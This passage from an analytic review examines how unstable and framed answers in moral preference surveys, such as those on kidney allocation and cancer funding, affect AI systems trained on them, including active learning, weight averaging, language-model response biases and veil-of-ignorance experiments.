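Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, used the same tasks for an invented cancer. Participants judged nine pairs of treatment programmes competing for funding. In each pair, one programme saved a larger share of patients, while the other relieved a symptom such as painful mouth sores. With invented numbers, the first programme might save 84% of patients but leave them with sores, while the second saves 80% and prevents the sores. In the matching task, someone might say that the first programme would have to save 82% to be as ethical as the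 second. Since it saves 84%, this answer counts as a preference for the first programme.

The table shows how often people favoured the option that saved more lives. The figures for killings come from the poster.

| What people judged | Choice | Rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killings, different people in each task | 60% | 53% | 92–93% |
| Killings, students tested twice | 54% | 52% | 86% |
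| Cancer programmes, different people in each task | 57% | 62% | 85% |
| Cancer programmes, students tested twice | 46% | 42% | 59% |

Matching gave more weight to lives saved in every comparison, while choice and rating gave similar results. In the last row, a hospital that followed these students' answers would fund the programme that relieved symptoms if it asked them to choose or rate, but the programme that saved more lives if it asked them to match.

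Lemli and Landy think people use a simple strategy when they choose or rate, such as focusing on the suffering they can easily picture. Filling in a blank makes them trade suffering against survival, so they pay more attention to the numbers. Students who said they trusted their intuition were slightly more likely to switch between the tasks.

That doesn't make matching the more accurate task, because matching requires a number that would make the two acts equal. Someone who thinks that no number of lives could justify a direct killing has no good answer to give. They could write a million, but might not think to. Bartels describes earlier studies in which some people refused to cause the loss of even one species of fish to save 20. A matching task can fail to reveal an absolute rule like this, just as a forced choice fails to reveal a wish for equality.

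The numbers the researchers print may also influence what people write. Someone who sees "five" and raises it a little because direct killing is horrifying might write 20 or 50. Since the researchers set the real number at 100, either answer counts as favouring the direct killing. This is only a suspicion, but it would help explain why matching had a smaller effect on the cancer programmes, which differed by no more than 12 percentage points in survival.

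The answers of students who took the tests twice, at least 13 days apart, also show how many individuals changed their preference. Across the nine pairs of cancer programmes, 24 to 33% of students in the matching task favoured the programme that saved more lives, but favoured the other programme in choice or rating. Another 13 to 22% switched in the opposite direction. On average, about 45% of answers changed, but many of them might have changed even if the students had done the same task twice. If ordinary wavering is equally common in both directions, the change of task accounts for about 12 of the 45 percentage points.

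Lemli and Landy also tested joint evaluation, using only the rating task. People who saw the programmes one at a time rated them about equally, but people who saw them in pairs preferred the one that saved more lives. For the pair involving tendonitis, the ratings were 6.14 and 5.99 when seen one at a time, and 6.86 and 5.57 when seen together. Lemli and Landy call this a preference reversal, although people went from no clear preference to having one.

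The cancer studies are small. The abstract gives 500 participants, but the samples left after exclusions add up to 413. In the online studies, over 40% of recruits failed a check in which one programme was better in every way, saving far more patients and also relieving a symptom. A survey without this check would have included their answers. Lemli and Landy suggest that some of them answered carelessly because the instructions called it a warm-up question.

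Lemli and Landy suggest that clinicians and administrators could use these effects deliberately, by showing treatments together to draw attention to survival or one at a time to draw attention to suffering. Someone designing a survey about medical priorities can influence the answers in the same way without meaning to.

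## Do changing answers mean carelessness, a change of mind or no settled view?

Suppose someone says on Monday that patient A should get a kidney, and on Thursday that patient B should. The survey records the same two answers whatever the reason for the change, but the reason affects how an AI builder should use them. If Monday's answer was a slip, the builder should discard it. If the person has changed their mind, Thursday's answer replaces it. If they consider the two patients about equal, either answer will do. If they had no view until they were asked, neither answer reflects a value they already held.

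### Four explanations

Most survey designers assume that each person has a fixed view but sometimes makes mistakes in reporting it. For example, someone might always think that the patient with children should come first, but one day choose the other patient because they misread the screen or weren't paying attention.

A person can change their answer without making a mistake or changing their values. If the two patients are almost equal by those values, a passing thought is enough to change the answer.

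In a real change of mind, the person has come to believe that having children shouldn't count, and would now reject their earlier answer.

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering. For example, someone may care about fairness and about saving lives but have no ranking of two particular patients until they have to choose between them. The ranking then depends partly on what they happen to notice.

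The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Asking repeatedly | Time taken | Easy and hard pairs | Reasons people give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value with error | Answers scatter around one favourite | Hasty answers are less stable | Slips occur on easy pairs too | The same each time |
| Near tie | Answers go back and forth | Slow on close pairs | Wavering on close pairs only | Good points on both sides |
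| Change of mind | One switch, and the new answer lasts | No clear prediction | Any pair that the new view affects | A new reason, and the person rejects the old answer |
| Constructed preference | Answers vary with what the person notices, and may settle with practice | Slow, while the person works it out | Most wavering where features conflict | Different from case to case, and sometimes new to the person |

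Error and near ties are especially hard to tell apart because the Bradley-Terry model treats them as one thing. If a person's scores for two patients differ by 3, the formula from the first section predicts that they pick their favourite 95% of the time, so two of their answers will differ about 9% of the time. If the scores differ by only 0.2, they pick their favourite 55% of the time, and two answers will differ about half the time. The person is equally careful in both cases. So Boerstler and colleagues' finding that people changed their answers more often on close calls doesn't rule out random error, which also changes answers most often when the gap is small.

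### The case for constructed preferences

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, uses an old joke about three baseball umpires to illustrate three views of how people report their values. The first umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, just as people might report a value that exists but that they perceive imperfectly. The second calls them as they are, just as people might know their values as directly as the multiplication table. The third says "They ain't nothing till I call them," just as people might create a value by stating it. Slovic thinks the research fits the third view best.

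His main evidence is that people rank the same options differently when the task changes, as they did with the killings and cancer programmes in the previous section. If carelessness caused this, people should stop doing it when they have a reason to concentrate. The original experiments used gambles. Economists repeated them with stronger financial incentives, and one even put the money on a desk in front of the participants, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated the reversals, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Researchers can repeat the questions in a moral survey, but they can't tell people which answer was right.

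An experiment Slovic published in 1975 bears on near ties. People first adjusted pairs of options until both seemed equally good, for example two typists who differed in speed and accuracy. In a later session they chose between the options they had made equal. They tended to pick the option that was better on the more important feature, such as the more accurate typist, though their choices should have been random if only overall value mattered. People who face a tie seem to look for a reason to break it, and to find that reason in the most important feature.

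Slovic says people also build preferences by ignoring what the options have in common, discarding small differences, or bringing in a new consideration that favours one side. He applies the idea to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as those between jobs or surgical treatments. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2019), in *Poorly Thought-Out Values* (probably a reissue of a much older chapter), likewise argue that people may have poorly formed or even incoherent values on complex, unfamiliar issues. People may need to construct a view on how to choose between kidney patients, because the choice is unfamiliar to almost everyone, but hardly anyone needs to do so on whether cruelty to children is wrong.

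### Six pairs of patients, asked again and again

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues tried to find out which kinds of change occur when people choose between kidney patients. They recruited 1,410 people through the survey company Qualtrics for up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Their results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and only 132 people completed all five.

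A session took about 22 minutes and contained 60 pairs of invented patients. The patients differed in eight features: child dependents, years of life gained, drinking, violent crimes, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session.

The researchers designed these six to range from easy to hard. In one easy pair, patient A would gain 15 years of life and patient B only 10, but B was better on all seven other features. In one hard pair, each patient was better on four features. Patient A had waited longer, could work more, had no criminal record and was of normal weight, while patient B had more children, would gain more years, did not drink and was less likely to reject the kidney. (In the researchers' own list of cases, two of the other pairs miss the intended balance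 by one feature.)

On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often on harder pairs. If they had clicked at random, the rate would have been 34 to 38% over the six to ten times that each person saw a pair. So most people seem to have leaned towards one patient even on hard pairs.

As in the study by Boerstler and colleagues, answers were less stable when the two options in a pair were close by the person's own standards. This time the researchers estimated those standards only from pairs that did not repeat, which makes this the better test. People who spread their attention over more features also gave less stable answers. In the researchers' regression, doubling the number of equally important features went with a drop in stability of about 8 percentage points, and a person's slowest answers were about 8 points less stable than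 their fastest.

These correlations don't quite establish Keswani and colleagues' conclusion that the instability is not just "random noise". If someone clicks at random, a model of their answers will give every feature a weight near zero. Every pair will then look like a close call for that person, and they will seem to consider many features equally, so noise can be mistaken for difficulty or complicated thinking. The comparison between easy and hard pairs is safer evidence because the researchers chose the trade-offs beforehand.

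Carelessness could still explain some of the changed answers. Suppose someone glances at one feature at random and picks whichever patient looks better on it. In the easy pair above, seven of the eight features favour B, so this person would pick B seven times out of eight. In the hard pair, their choice would be close to a coin toss. Skimming would therefore produce more changed answers on hard pairs, just as a near tie would. The attention checks wouldn't catch skimming, because every feature that differed in those checks favoured the same patient.

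The response times count against skimming as the main cause of changed answers. If it were, people's slower answers should have been steadier, and they weren't. Slow, unsteady answers fit a near tie between the options, or a preference the person is still forming.

### Did people change how they decide?

Someone who changes their mind about whether children should count ought to answer many pairs differently, not only the six that repeat. To look for such changes, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session. They measured model stability, which is how closely the predictions of a person's choices match between the models from two sessions.

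The calculation starts by giving two models of the same person 10,000 random pairs of patients and counting how often they pick the same patient. Some agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers correct for it:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6. A score of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

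Models from sessions further apart agreed less, as would be expected if people's views changed gradually. But the correlation was only −0.12 (the researchers mistakenly call it positive), so the time between sessions accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in agreement. Much of the rest may be estimation error like that found by Boerstler and colleagues, since each model's eight weights were estimated from 60 answers.

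The researchers then split the participants at the median on both response stability and model stability, which gave four groups:

| Group | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable models | 147 | Relied on few features at first, then even more on the most important one |
| Stable answers, changing models | 49 | Started with more features, then narrowed in the same way |
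| Changing answers, stable models | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Changing answers, changing models | 153 | Used the most features, and weighted them differently from session to session |

We can't tell from these numbers how many people lack a settled view. A split at the median labels half the sample unstable on each measure, however steady everyone is. The measure behind the second split also adds up the model stability scores between consecutive sessions, so a person with three sessions has two scores to add and a person with five has four. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, some people may be in a "changing" group only because they left the study early.

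The researchers suggest two possible explanations for the 153 people whose answers and models both changed. These people may treat every pair as a fresh problem, or their answers may be more random. To show that the weights really changed, the researchers report a correlation of 0.74 between the session number and the total change in weights so far. But that total can't go down, so it would rise for anybody. It was high in this group compared with the others, but random answers would also make the estimated weights vary. The group answered faster than the 55 people with changing answers and stable models, which suggests that some of its members were not thinking very hard.

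### Can a model predict the later answers?

Another way to separate noise from change is to test how well a model predicts people's answers. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. The network scored each patient and turned the scores into choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. It made 16 more mistakes per 100 answers for the least stable group than for the most stable one.

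The researchers also further trained GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's answers pooled together. Its error rate was only 0.05 higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. It made more mistakes than the individual models in all four groups, and the gap shrank because the increase was largest for the most stable group.

A high error rate could come from random answers or from changing values. Random answers stay equally hard to predict over time, but if a person's values drift, a model trained on their first session should get worse as the sessions go on. For the least stable group, errors rose over time when the researchers trained the model on the first, third or fourth session. When they trained it on the second, the rise just missed statistical significance.

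But the rise was small. The researchers' regression implies that a model based on answers from the first session would mispredict about 27% of answers soon afterwards and about 31% some 240 answers later. For the most stable group, the figures are about 15% and 17%. The least stable people were hard to predict from the beginning and became only slightly harder to predict, so lasting changes of mind probably account for a small part of their instability.

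We could learn more about why answers changed from the repeated pairs, because each appeared twice per session. Someone who changed their mind between Monday and Thursday should give the same answer both times on Monday and a different answer both times on Thursday. Someone who finds the options nearly tied, or who clicks carelessly, should contradict themselves almost as often within a session as between sessions. The stability score combines both kinds of contradiction, so it can't show which was more common.

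### Fatigue or learning?

The 196 people with stable answers did change in one way, by coming to rely more on whichever feature mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues think mental fatigue could explain this. By the third or fourth session, people who have already judged well over a hundred pairs may look only at the years of life gained. But learning could also explain it, since people often start with a complicated way of deciding and simplify it once they know what they care about.

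A builder should prefer people's early answers if they were getting tired, because at first they still considered everything on the screen, but their later answers if they were learning, because by then they had worked out a view. Both explanations predict the same choices, with people using fewer features and answering more steadily over time, so collecting more choices of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

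A break between sessions might help distinguish tiredness from learning what matters, because only people who were merely tired should go back to considering more features at the start of the next session. But people can also get bored with a whole study, and a two-day break won't fix that. Researchers would do better to ask people why they stopped considering the other features, or to show them an early answer and a late one and ask which they stand by.

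Keswani and colleagues asked those who finished all five sessions how they had decided. People with stable answers were, if anything, worse at describing their own choices. They rated more features as important than their choices suggested, although this result was only just significant. Neither their rankings of the features nor their written explanations showed a clear difference. Perhaps they described how they thought one ought to decide but took a shortcut when choosing. Or the unstable groups may have looked more accurate than they were, because noisy answers make a model spread its weights over many features, and people also name many features when they list everything they considered.

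### What people say while they decide

A record of clicks leaves out people's reasons, so Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about theirs for an earlier study, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making*. The participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee that writes the rules for allocating kidneys. They discussed which features should count and then talked through three pairs of patients. Two of the pairs came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, where many people had changed their answers.

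In one of the two, patient A had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B had no dependents and would gain 20. Twelve people chose A and eight chose B. One person who chose B called the decision really difficult and settled it by the years of life gained. One who chose A thought the good and bad points cancelled out, and picked A for having waited longer. Another chose A because ten more years could mean leaving behind a young adult rather than a child, but expected to lose sleep over the decision.

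All three seem to have faced a near tie, and each broke it with a reason, like the people who chose between equally good typists. If another reason had come to mind, they might have picked the other patient. A decision can therefore be a near tie and also involve a constructed preference, because the person constructs the part of the answer that their values leave open.

In the interviews, people also weighed the same feature differently from case to case. One person gave waiting time more weight in one pair than in another because the patients in that pair were closer on everything else. Two thought that dependents matter only when they are young, or when the patient is young. Another ignored a two-year difference in waiting time and saw no important difference between having one dependent and having two.

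Slovic would see these as ways of constructing a preference, but some could equally be settled rules. A person could follow the rule "look at waiting time only when the rest is close" for years without contradicting themselves. A model with one fixed weight per feature can't represent that rule. If Monday's session had more close pairs than Thursday's, the model's weight for waiting time would be lower on Thursday, even though the person's rule hadn't changed. Half of the people interviewed used rules that don't fit such a model, so some of the model instability in the larger study may come from the models themselves.

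Four of the 20 interviewees did change an opinion during the interview. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two of them changed their minds about whether dependents matter. Another had said that working hours shouldn't count, then decided during one of the comparisons that they might indicate a patient's quality of life after the transplant. A survey would have recorded that change as an inconsistency and missed the reason for it. Each person gave only one interview, so nobody knows whether the new opinions lasted.

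Six people said they were unsure of their judgements, and some added that they might decide differently if they knew more about the patients. This suggests another cause of changing answers, beyond the four explanations. If a question doesn't give the ages of the dependents, someone may picture toddlers on Monday and teenagers on Thursday, and answer differently even though their values haven't changed.

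Interviews are imperfect evidence because asking people for a reason can prompt them to invent one. The change of view about dependents might never have happened in a survey that didn't ask for reasons. Still, most participants said they preferred to assign weights to the features and compare the patients' totals, but could give only relative weights, not exact ones. This suggests that they didn't already have a complete set of weights when they answered, although people can care about something without being able to put a number on it.

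### Which explanation fits which cases?

Slips such as misclicks explain the rare changes on easy questions, such as the roughly 1% of answers that changed on the easy pairs of kidney patients in Boerstler and colleagues' study. Misclicks should be about as common on hard pairs, so they can't explain why 10 or 20% of answers change there. Skimming might explain the changes for some of the people who answered quickly and inconsistently.

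A near tie best explains most of the wavering between kidney patients. People generally lean towards one patient, take longer over the answers that waver, and describe good points on both sides when asked. A near tie explains the sacrificial dilemmas less well. Someone who is nearly undecided about pushing the man off the footbridge should move a little around the middle of the scale, but those who changed sides in the study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong moved much further on average. Either they had changed their minds, or they were forming a new judgement each time. Lasting changes of mind were probably not the main cause, since reversals hardly increased over the years in the questionnaires that Rehren reanalysed.

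People do change their minds, but the evidence for this comes mostly from conversations. In surveys that last a week or two, changes of mind seem to be a minor reason that answers change.

The idea that people construct their preferences as they answer best explains the effects of wording, order and task. Random error would shift answers in both directions, and so would people breaking ties in their own ways. Neither explains why so many people shift the same way when a question says that 400 people will die rather than that 200 will be saved. Something in the question must be influencing them, and it will most easily sway those who were already close to a tie.

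People still construct these preferences from values they already held. Almost everyone in the interviews said, without prompting, that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should play no part in who gets a kidney. But few had worked out how many extra years of life should outweigh having a dependent child, which is the kind of trade-off a survey of pairwise comparisons is designed to measure.

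## What happens to an AI system trained on unstable or framed answers?

Wavering and framing distort a survey in different ways, and a builder can add further errors when turning the answers into a model.

### Random error and bias

Suppose 60% of people favour patient A, and everyone gives the opposite of their real view 15% of the time. Of every 100 people, 60 favour A, and 51 of them say so. Another 40 favour B, and 6 of them say A. The survey shows 57% for A. In general, if a share *p* favours A and answers flip at a rate *e*, then

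observed share = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = 50% + (1 − 2*e*)(*p* − 50%)

When the flip rate *e* is 15%, A's lead over an even split shrinks to 70% of its true size, from ten points to seven. A keeps its majority at any flip rate below 50%, and researchers who know the rate can calculate the true share. But they need about twice as many respondents as they would without flips to be equally sure which option is ahead, because (10/7)² is roughly 2.

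The formula assumes that supporters of A and B are equally likely to flip. If A's supporters are less sure and flip 25% of the time, while B's supporters flip only 5% of the time, the survey records 45 + 2 = 47% for A. The recorded majority then favours B, even if the wording has no effect. A survey that asks each person once can't detect this, but asking everyone several times would reveal it, because most of A's supporters would still choose A more often than B.

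Now suppose 52% favour A, nobody wavers, and the wording costs A five points. The survey shows 47%. Every new respondent reads the same wording, so a larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more certain:

| Respondents | Margin of error | Chance that the survey shows A ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10 points | About 1 in 4 |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | About 3% |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.1 points | Practically none |

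A loss of five points is modest compared with many of the framing effects described earlier, but the finished system can increase its effect. If 53% of people favour patient B, a program that always picks the more popular patient will give B the kidney every time.

Builders often test a model by hiding some of the survey answers and checking whether the model predicts them. This test can't detect a framing effect, because the hidden answers came from the same questions as the rest. A model that has learned the effect of the wording will score better than one that has learned what people would say without it. Noothigattu and colleagues had a related problem with the Moral Machine. They could check how well their program learned the preferences of simulated voters, but they couldn't repeat that check on the real data because nobody knows what the 1.3 million real voters would have chosen together.

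### When the formula doesn't fit the person

Fitting a model can add errors even when every answer is stable and every question is neutrally worded. Suppose someone treats all patients who would gain at least 10 years of life as equal on that factor, then gives the kidney to whoever has more dependents. If patient A would gain 30 years and has no dependents, and patient B would gain 12 years and has one, this person always chooses B.

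A linear score can't represent the cut-off. In many other pairs, one patient falls below 10 years and loses, so training gives every year some weight. With the weights from the first section (0.10 per year and 0.40 per dependent), A scores 3.0 and B scores 1.6, so the model predicts that the person will choose A about 80% of the time. More answers of the same kind won't fix this.

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) traces the philosophical objection to Shelly Kagan's 1988 article "The Additive Fallacy". Kagan argued that we can't always judge an act by adding up separate weights for its features, because the weight of one feature may depend on another, as it did for some of the people interviewed about kidneys. A builder can add a term for a particular combination of features, but must first think of that combination,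 and needs more answers to estimate each extra term.

### Choosing the most informative questions

Moral surveys are tiring, so builders would like to ask fewer questions. One way to do this is active learning, in which a program chooses each question based on the earlier answers. The program shows a person a pair of patients, records the choice, updates its model of the person and then looks for the pair that would improve that model most.

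If the program already predicts with 99% probability that someone will choose A, it gains almost nothing by asking. One common method therefore picks the pair for which the current model's prediction is closest to 50/50. Another, Bayesian active learning, keeps track of many possible sets of weights and looks for a pair for which they predict different choices. As the model improves, the pairs it has trouble predicting tend to be ones the person finds hard too, and people's answers are least stable on those questions.

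Keswani and colleagues identify three assumptions behind the method:

- The person's preferences stay the same and don't depend on the order of the questions.
- The program uses a formula that suits the way the person decides.
- The answers contain only limited noise.

They tested what happens when these assumptions fail, using simulated people whose true preferences they knew. Each simulated person answered between 5 and 50 comparisons, and the researchers then checked the fitted model on 1,000 new ones. They compared both active methods with random questioning and averaged the results over 50 simulated people in each setting.

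| What the simulated person did | How active learning compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Changed preferences once, with 5 features per case | The Bayesian method often moved ahead again within 10 to 20 questions |
| Changed preferences after 20 or 30 answers, with 10 features | Often no better, and sometimes worse |
| Followed if-then rules that a linear score can't represent | Little or no gain |
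| Wavered when two cases had similar scores | The Bayesian method stayed ahead, even with a lot of noise |
| Used slightly different weights for each question | A gain only when the differences were small |

Active learning recovers slowly when a person changes their mind because it chose its questions to suit the old preferences. Random questions are less efficient at first, but they don't depend on what the person said earlier.

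The results are fairly encouraging for people who mostly know what they care about and waver on near ties, but less so for people who weigh the features differently from day to day. The first pattern seems to be the most common in the kidney studies. Keswani and colleagues suggest remedies, such as ignoring early answers or giving recent ones more weight, but a builder has to know which problem a person has before choosing one.

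The study has no human participants, and its simulated people don't react to wording or question order. Real people might find active learning harder than the simulations suggest. The method would show them one difficult pair after another, and the pairs might be very similar. Order effects may be strongest when cases are similar.

### What averaging does to minorities

After modelling each person, a builder still has to combine the models. The program by Noothigattu and colleagues averages the weights in people's models. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) worked out how this averaging affects a minority that disagrees with everyone else.

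They treat a person's weights as an arrow. With two features, an arrow pointing right could mean that only years of life count, and an arrow pointing up that only dependents count. The angle between two people's arrows shows how much they disagree. If the differences between the cases are equally likely to point in any direction, the share of pairs of cases they disagree about is the angle divided by 180 degrees. The right and up arrows are 90 degrees apart, so these two people disagree about half of all pairs.

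Suppose 70% of the population points right and 30% points up. Their average is an arrow that goes 0.7 to the right and 0.3 up, about 23 degrees from the majority's. It matches the minority's answer in 23/90 of the disputed pairs, or about 26%, slightly less than the minority's 30% share of the population. The minority gets its way in a smaller share of disputes when the two groups are further apart. If they are 150 degrees apart, the average turns only 19 degrees towards the minority and matches its answer in 19/150 of the disputed pairs, or about 13%.

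That is still better for the minority than a separate vote on every pair, because the minority would lose every vote if each group voted as a block. Whether a minority should win in proportion to its numbers is a moral question, and a builder who averages the weights has answered it, perhaps without noticing.

The result gets worse for the minority if people answer strategically. In the 90-degree example, members of the majority could cancel the minority's influence completely by claiming, with the right amount of exaggeration, that dependents should count against a patient. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups reach a point where neither gains by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. No such point exists when the groups are close in size and almost opposite in their views.

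Strategic answers seem unlikely on a website like the Moral Machine, where visitors don't know how others will answer or whether anyone will use the result. They are more plausible if a hospital asks patient groups to help set binding weights. The proof also simplifies a great deal by assuming that everyone in a group has identical views and reports their weights directly.

Feffer and colleagues consider two other ways to combine the answers. A builder could take the median of each weight, which removes one person's incentive to exaggerate, but in their model the majority then wins every dispute. Or a program could pick one person at random and follow that person's preferences. The 30% minority would then win 30% of disputes on average, and nobody would gain by lying. Critics object that this leaves too much to chance, and it would be an odd way to decide how every car should behave.

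Inconsistent answers also pull a person's weights towards zero, which can reduce that person's influence on the system. If one person firmly favours the young and two lean towards the old but waver, their weights for youth might be +2.0, −0.8 and −0.8. The average is about +0.13, which favours the young even though two of the three people lean towards the old. A builder could prevent this by scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, as Feffer and colleagues do, but that would count a barely formed opinion as much as a firm one.

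I suspect that averaging the unadjusted weights favours people with simple rules, who gave the most stable answers in the larger kidney study. Someone who always saves the younger patient is easy to model, but their view may not be better thought out than other people's.

### Could language models replace or check respondents?

A language model can answer thousands of moral questions cheaply. In a 2023 study by Dillion and colleagues, GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the match depended on familiar text, so they reworded 30 of the scenarios slightly to change what happened in them. In one, a person cuts off a village elder's beard "to shame him", which people rated −2.94 on average and GPT-4o-mini rated −3.90. When "shame"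 became "shave", people's average rating rose to 0.48, while the model's barely changed, to −3.82.

The model's ratings also varied far less than people's. On the "shave" version, the standard deviation was 2.26 for people and 0.17 for the model, so a builder who relied on the model would miss most of the disagreement among people. The averages may not suit every population either. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which language models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of others.

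Models also have their own response biases. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, your roommate needs help while you are on an important call. A model may say "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call and when asked whether you should stay on it. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found this bias towards "no" in most of the models they tested, but not in people. The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did.

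These biases probably came from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. According to Dolan's report on the study, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (2025), the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, but the version without that training had neither. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, concludes that people's ratings of a model's responses aren't enough to detect such problems. A rater who sees one reasonable "no" at a time can't notice that the model's answer to the opposite question would also be "no". So a system trained on human judgements can acquire an inconsistency that the people don't have. However, the comparison covers only one family of models, and chatbot training involves more than ratings.

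The models in that study date from 2024, but newer ones have similar problems. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 dilemmas. Every model showed some bias caused by the form of the answer, though the kind varied. Without its reasoning mode, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a strong bias towards the word "no" and a slight one towards whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna had little bias towards either word, but it favoured the affirmative verdict even when the labels were neutral. Reasoning changed the mix of biases but did not remove them.

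Other studies changed the question's layout or sentence structure. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) reports that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" can affect the answers. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) put 14 scenarios to 23 models in four sentence forms, including "should" and "should not". For a typical model and scenario, support for the same action differed by about 52 percentage points between the most and least favourable forms. This figure may overstate the problem, because two of the forms used "even if" or "not … if", and it's debatable whether those mean the same as a plain "should".

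Averaging a model's answers can hide their instability. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, without letting them reason first. In 26 of 30 sets of questions, swapping the order of the two options changed the ranking of moral principles, or changed where the answers failed to form one. Averaging each model's answers still produced a tidy ranking for four of the five models. For at least three of those four, the ranking did not match the result from any single set of questions.

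Researchers may still be able to measure a model's moral views more reliably. Huang found that models gave fairly consistent ratings on graded scales, and that these ratings largely agreed with the decisions the models wrote in their own words (median correlation 0.87). But a consistent model could disagree with the people it is supposed to represent.

It is also unclear whether researchers could check a survey's wording by showing a model two versions of a question before paying people to answer them. The bias towards "no" might produce a false alarm about wording that doesn't affect people, while a model that overlooks the change from "shame" to "shave" could miss a difference that matters to them. None of these studies shows that a model can reliably predict which wordings will change people's answers. Schröder and colleagues advise checking models against human answers for every new use,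 which would cancel much of the saving.

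## Do reasons, reflection and discussion lead to better answers?

People answer most survey questions in seconds and give no reason. Researchers have tried to get better answers by hiding people's own interests from them, interviewing them about their values, giving them information, or having them respond to one another. These methods often change what people say, but they are worth the extra time only if the new answers deserve more weight than the old ones.

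### Considered judgements

The usual argument that reasons, reflection and discussion lead to better answers comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he distinguished considered judgements from people's other opinions. To find our considered judgements, we set aside any that we made hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when we stood to gain from the answer. The remaining judgements may still be wrong, but we have more reason to trust them because some common causes of error were absent when we made them.

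Rawls then proposed looking for principles that fit these judgements. Someone might believe that the patient who has waited longest should always get the kidney, and also that a dying child who joined the list yesterday should go first. They would have to drop one of these views or add an exception. Rawls called the end point of such adjustments reflective equilibrium, where a person's principles and their judgements about cases support each other.

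Rawls would start from cases people are sure about, work out principles from them, and use those principles to settle the hard cases. He would set aside answers people were unsure of. A one-shot survey does nearly the opposite, because the kidney pairs that interest researchers most are the ones people hesitate over.

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt objected that making our moral beliefs fit together may only rearrange our prejudices. Extra time can also help people find better excuses for what they already thought. There is therefore strong reason to think reflection improves an answer when it removes a known source of error, but weaker reason when it only makes people feel more settled.

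### Choosing without knowing your own position

Self-interest is a known source of error, and Rawls had a way to remove it. He imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. Iason Gabriel suggested in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that people could choose principles for AI in the same way. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the idea in five online studies with 2,508 people in Britain. The basic procedure went like this:

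1. The participant joins a group of four who harvest trees for money. Each has a separate field, and some fields have far more trees than others.
2. An AI assistant will help the group by following one of two principles. It either collects as many trees as possible, which means working in the richest fields, or collects trees for the players with the poorest fields.
3. The participant chooses the principle. Some participants already know which field they have, while those behind the veil find out afterwards.
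4. After the harvest, the participant gets a new field at random and says which principle they would choose for another round.

The other three players were really computer bots. People behind the veil chose to help the worst-off more often in four of the five studies:

| Study | People analysed | What was different | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | Basic version | 9.3 |
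| 2 | 776 | Same, with more people | 2.6 |
| 3 | 707 | Participants harvested trees in a video game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 213 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 196 | The principles had only the names "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

If half of the people who knew their field chose to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of those behind the veil did. The two large studies are more reliable, since the estimate of 9.3 has a margin of error from 2.7 to 37.6.

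Weidinger and colleagues also claim that choices made behind the veil last longer. In Study 2, they looked at people who were in a poor field when they chose to help the worst-off and then moved to a rich one, where the same choice would cost them money. Of those who had chosen behind the veil, 66% stuck with their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field.

That comparison makes the veil look better than it is. People who knew they had a poor field could choose to help the worst-off because it benefited them, and would naturally drop the principle once it no longer did. Their switching shows that selfish choices change with people's interests, but it is weak evidence about reflection. The veil also didn't make people more likely to keep the other principle. Only 29% of the people who had chosen the largest harvest behind the veil stuck with it after moving to a poor field,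 compared with 33% of those who had known their field when they chose.

The second choice was hypothetical and came within a session of about 11 minutes. Weidinger and colleagues did not bring anyone back on another day, so the results don't show whether a choice made behind the veil is more stable from one day to another, as measured in the kidney studies.

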